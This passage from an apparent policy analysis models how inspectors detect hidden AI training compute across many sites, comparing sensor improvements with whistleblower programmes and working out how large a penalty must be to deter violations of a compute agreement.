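The verifier gains more from raising the floor when the curve is steeper, because the evader then needs to shrink its sites less to offset better sensors. If k doubles and b is 3, sites 21% smaller are as hard to see as the old ones were before. If b is 1.5, they have to be 37% smaller, so the evader needs many more sites, each with its own floor. The evader can respond to a higher floor only by merging sites, which makes them easier to see.

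Wasted computing shifts this comparison in favour of sensors. With waste of n^g, the exponents depend on b(1 − g) instead of b. At b = 2 and g = 0.3, the best division gave a 73% chance of a find. Doubling the floor raises that to 80%, and doubling k raises it to 88%. The two investments are equally good only if b is about 2.9. Because of waste, each extra site already requires more chips, so an evader facing better sensors has less room to shrink its sites.

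"Doubling k" means doubling the size-dependent exposure at the sizes that the evader uses. If the evader has 500 H100e in each building, a program that became better at recognising cooling towers would help only by keeping that evader from moving to larger sites. A sensor that improved most at small sites would also lower b, which is worth more than the same improvement at every size.

Nobody has published the cost of doubling the floor or k, so we can't use the formula to tell which is better value, but we can use it to compare their effects. If the whistleblower programme that Rahman proposes tripled the floor, it would raise the chance of a find from 33% to 50% at b = 2 and without waste. A sensor programme would have to triple k to match that.

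### How large a penalty deters

A 33% chance of detection may still be enough to prevent a violation if the penalty is heavy. Let G be the evader's gain if nobody finds the project, F its loss if somebody does, and P the chance of a find. Obeying the agreement is worth 0. The evader stays within the rules if

(1 − P)·G < P·F, or F/G > (1 − P)/P.

At P = 33%, the penalty must exceed about twice the gain to make violating unprofitable. The same condition applied to the fresh monthly draw of visits, where a penalty equal to the gain required a 50% chance of a visit to remove the profit. The relevant P is the lowest one the evader can reach by choosing the number and size of its sites.

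The condition assumes that the evader loses the gain G if the verifier discovers the project. If the discovery comes only after the evader has trained and copied the model, the evader keeps G and incurs F, so F/G has to exceed 1/P.

| Chance of a find | Penalty needed if the find comes in time | Penalty needed if the evader keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the gain | 10 times |
| 33% | 2 times | 3 times |
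| 49% | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 73% | 0.4 times | 1.4 times |

False accusations weaken deterrence because they make complying less attractive. If an innocent party has a 5% chance of suffering the full penalty, the ratio needed at P = 33% rises from 2 to 2.4. The verifier can avoid this by using visits to clear up false alarms before anyone imposes a penalty.

One penalty can deter projects of every size if the evader's gain is proportional to its capacity. In the worked example without waste, the evader's least exposure is 0.00004 per H100e, so a penalty larger than the gain from 25,000 H100e (1 divided by 0.00004) is enough. A penalty of twice the gain from 10,000 H100e would deter a project of that size but not one of 2,600 H100e, which has only a 10% chance of being found. Proportional gain is a doubtful assumption, however, because a model below some level of ability may be worth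 nothing to the evader.

The gain also changes with time. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models actors as weighing the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so as costs fall, more actors have a reason to try. Suppose a capability is worth 10 to an evader, the evader bears the project's cost whether or not the verifier finds it, and the verifier has a one-third chance of finding it. If the project costs 6, a penalty of 2 is enough to deter it. If the cost falls to 2, the penalty has to be 14.
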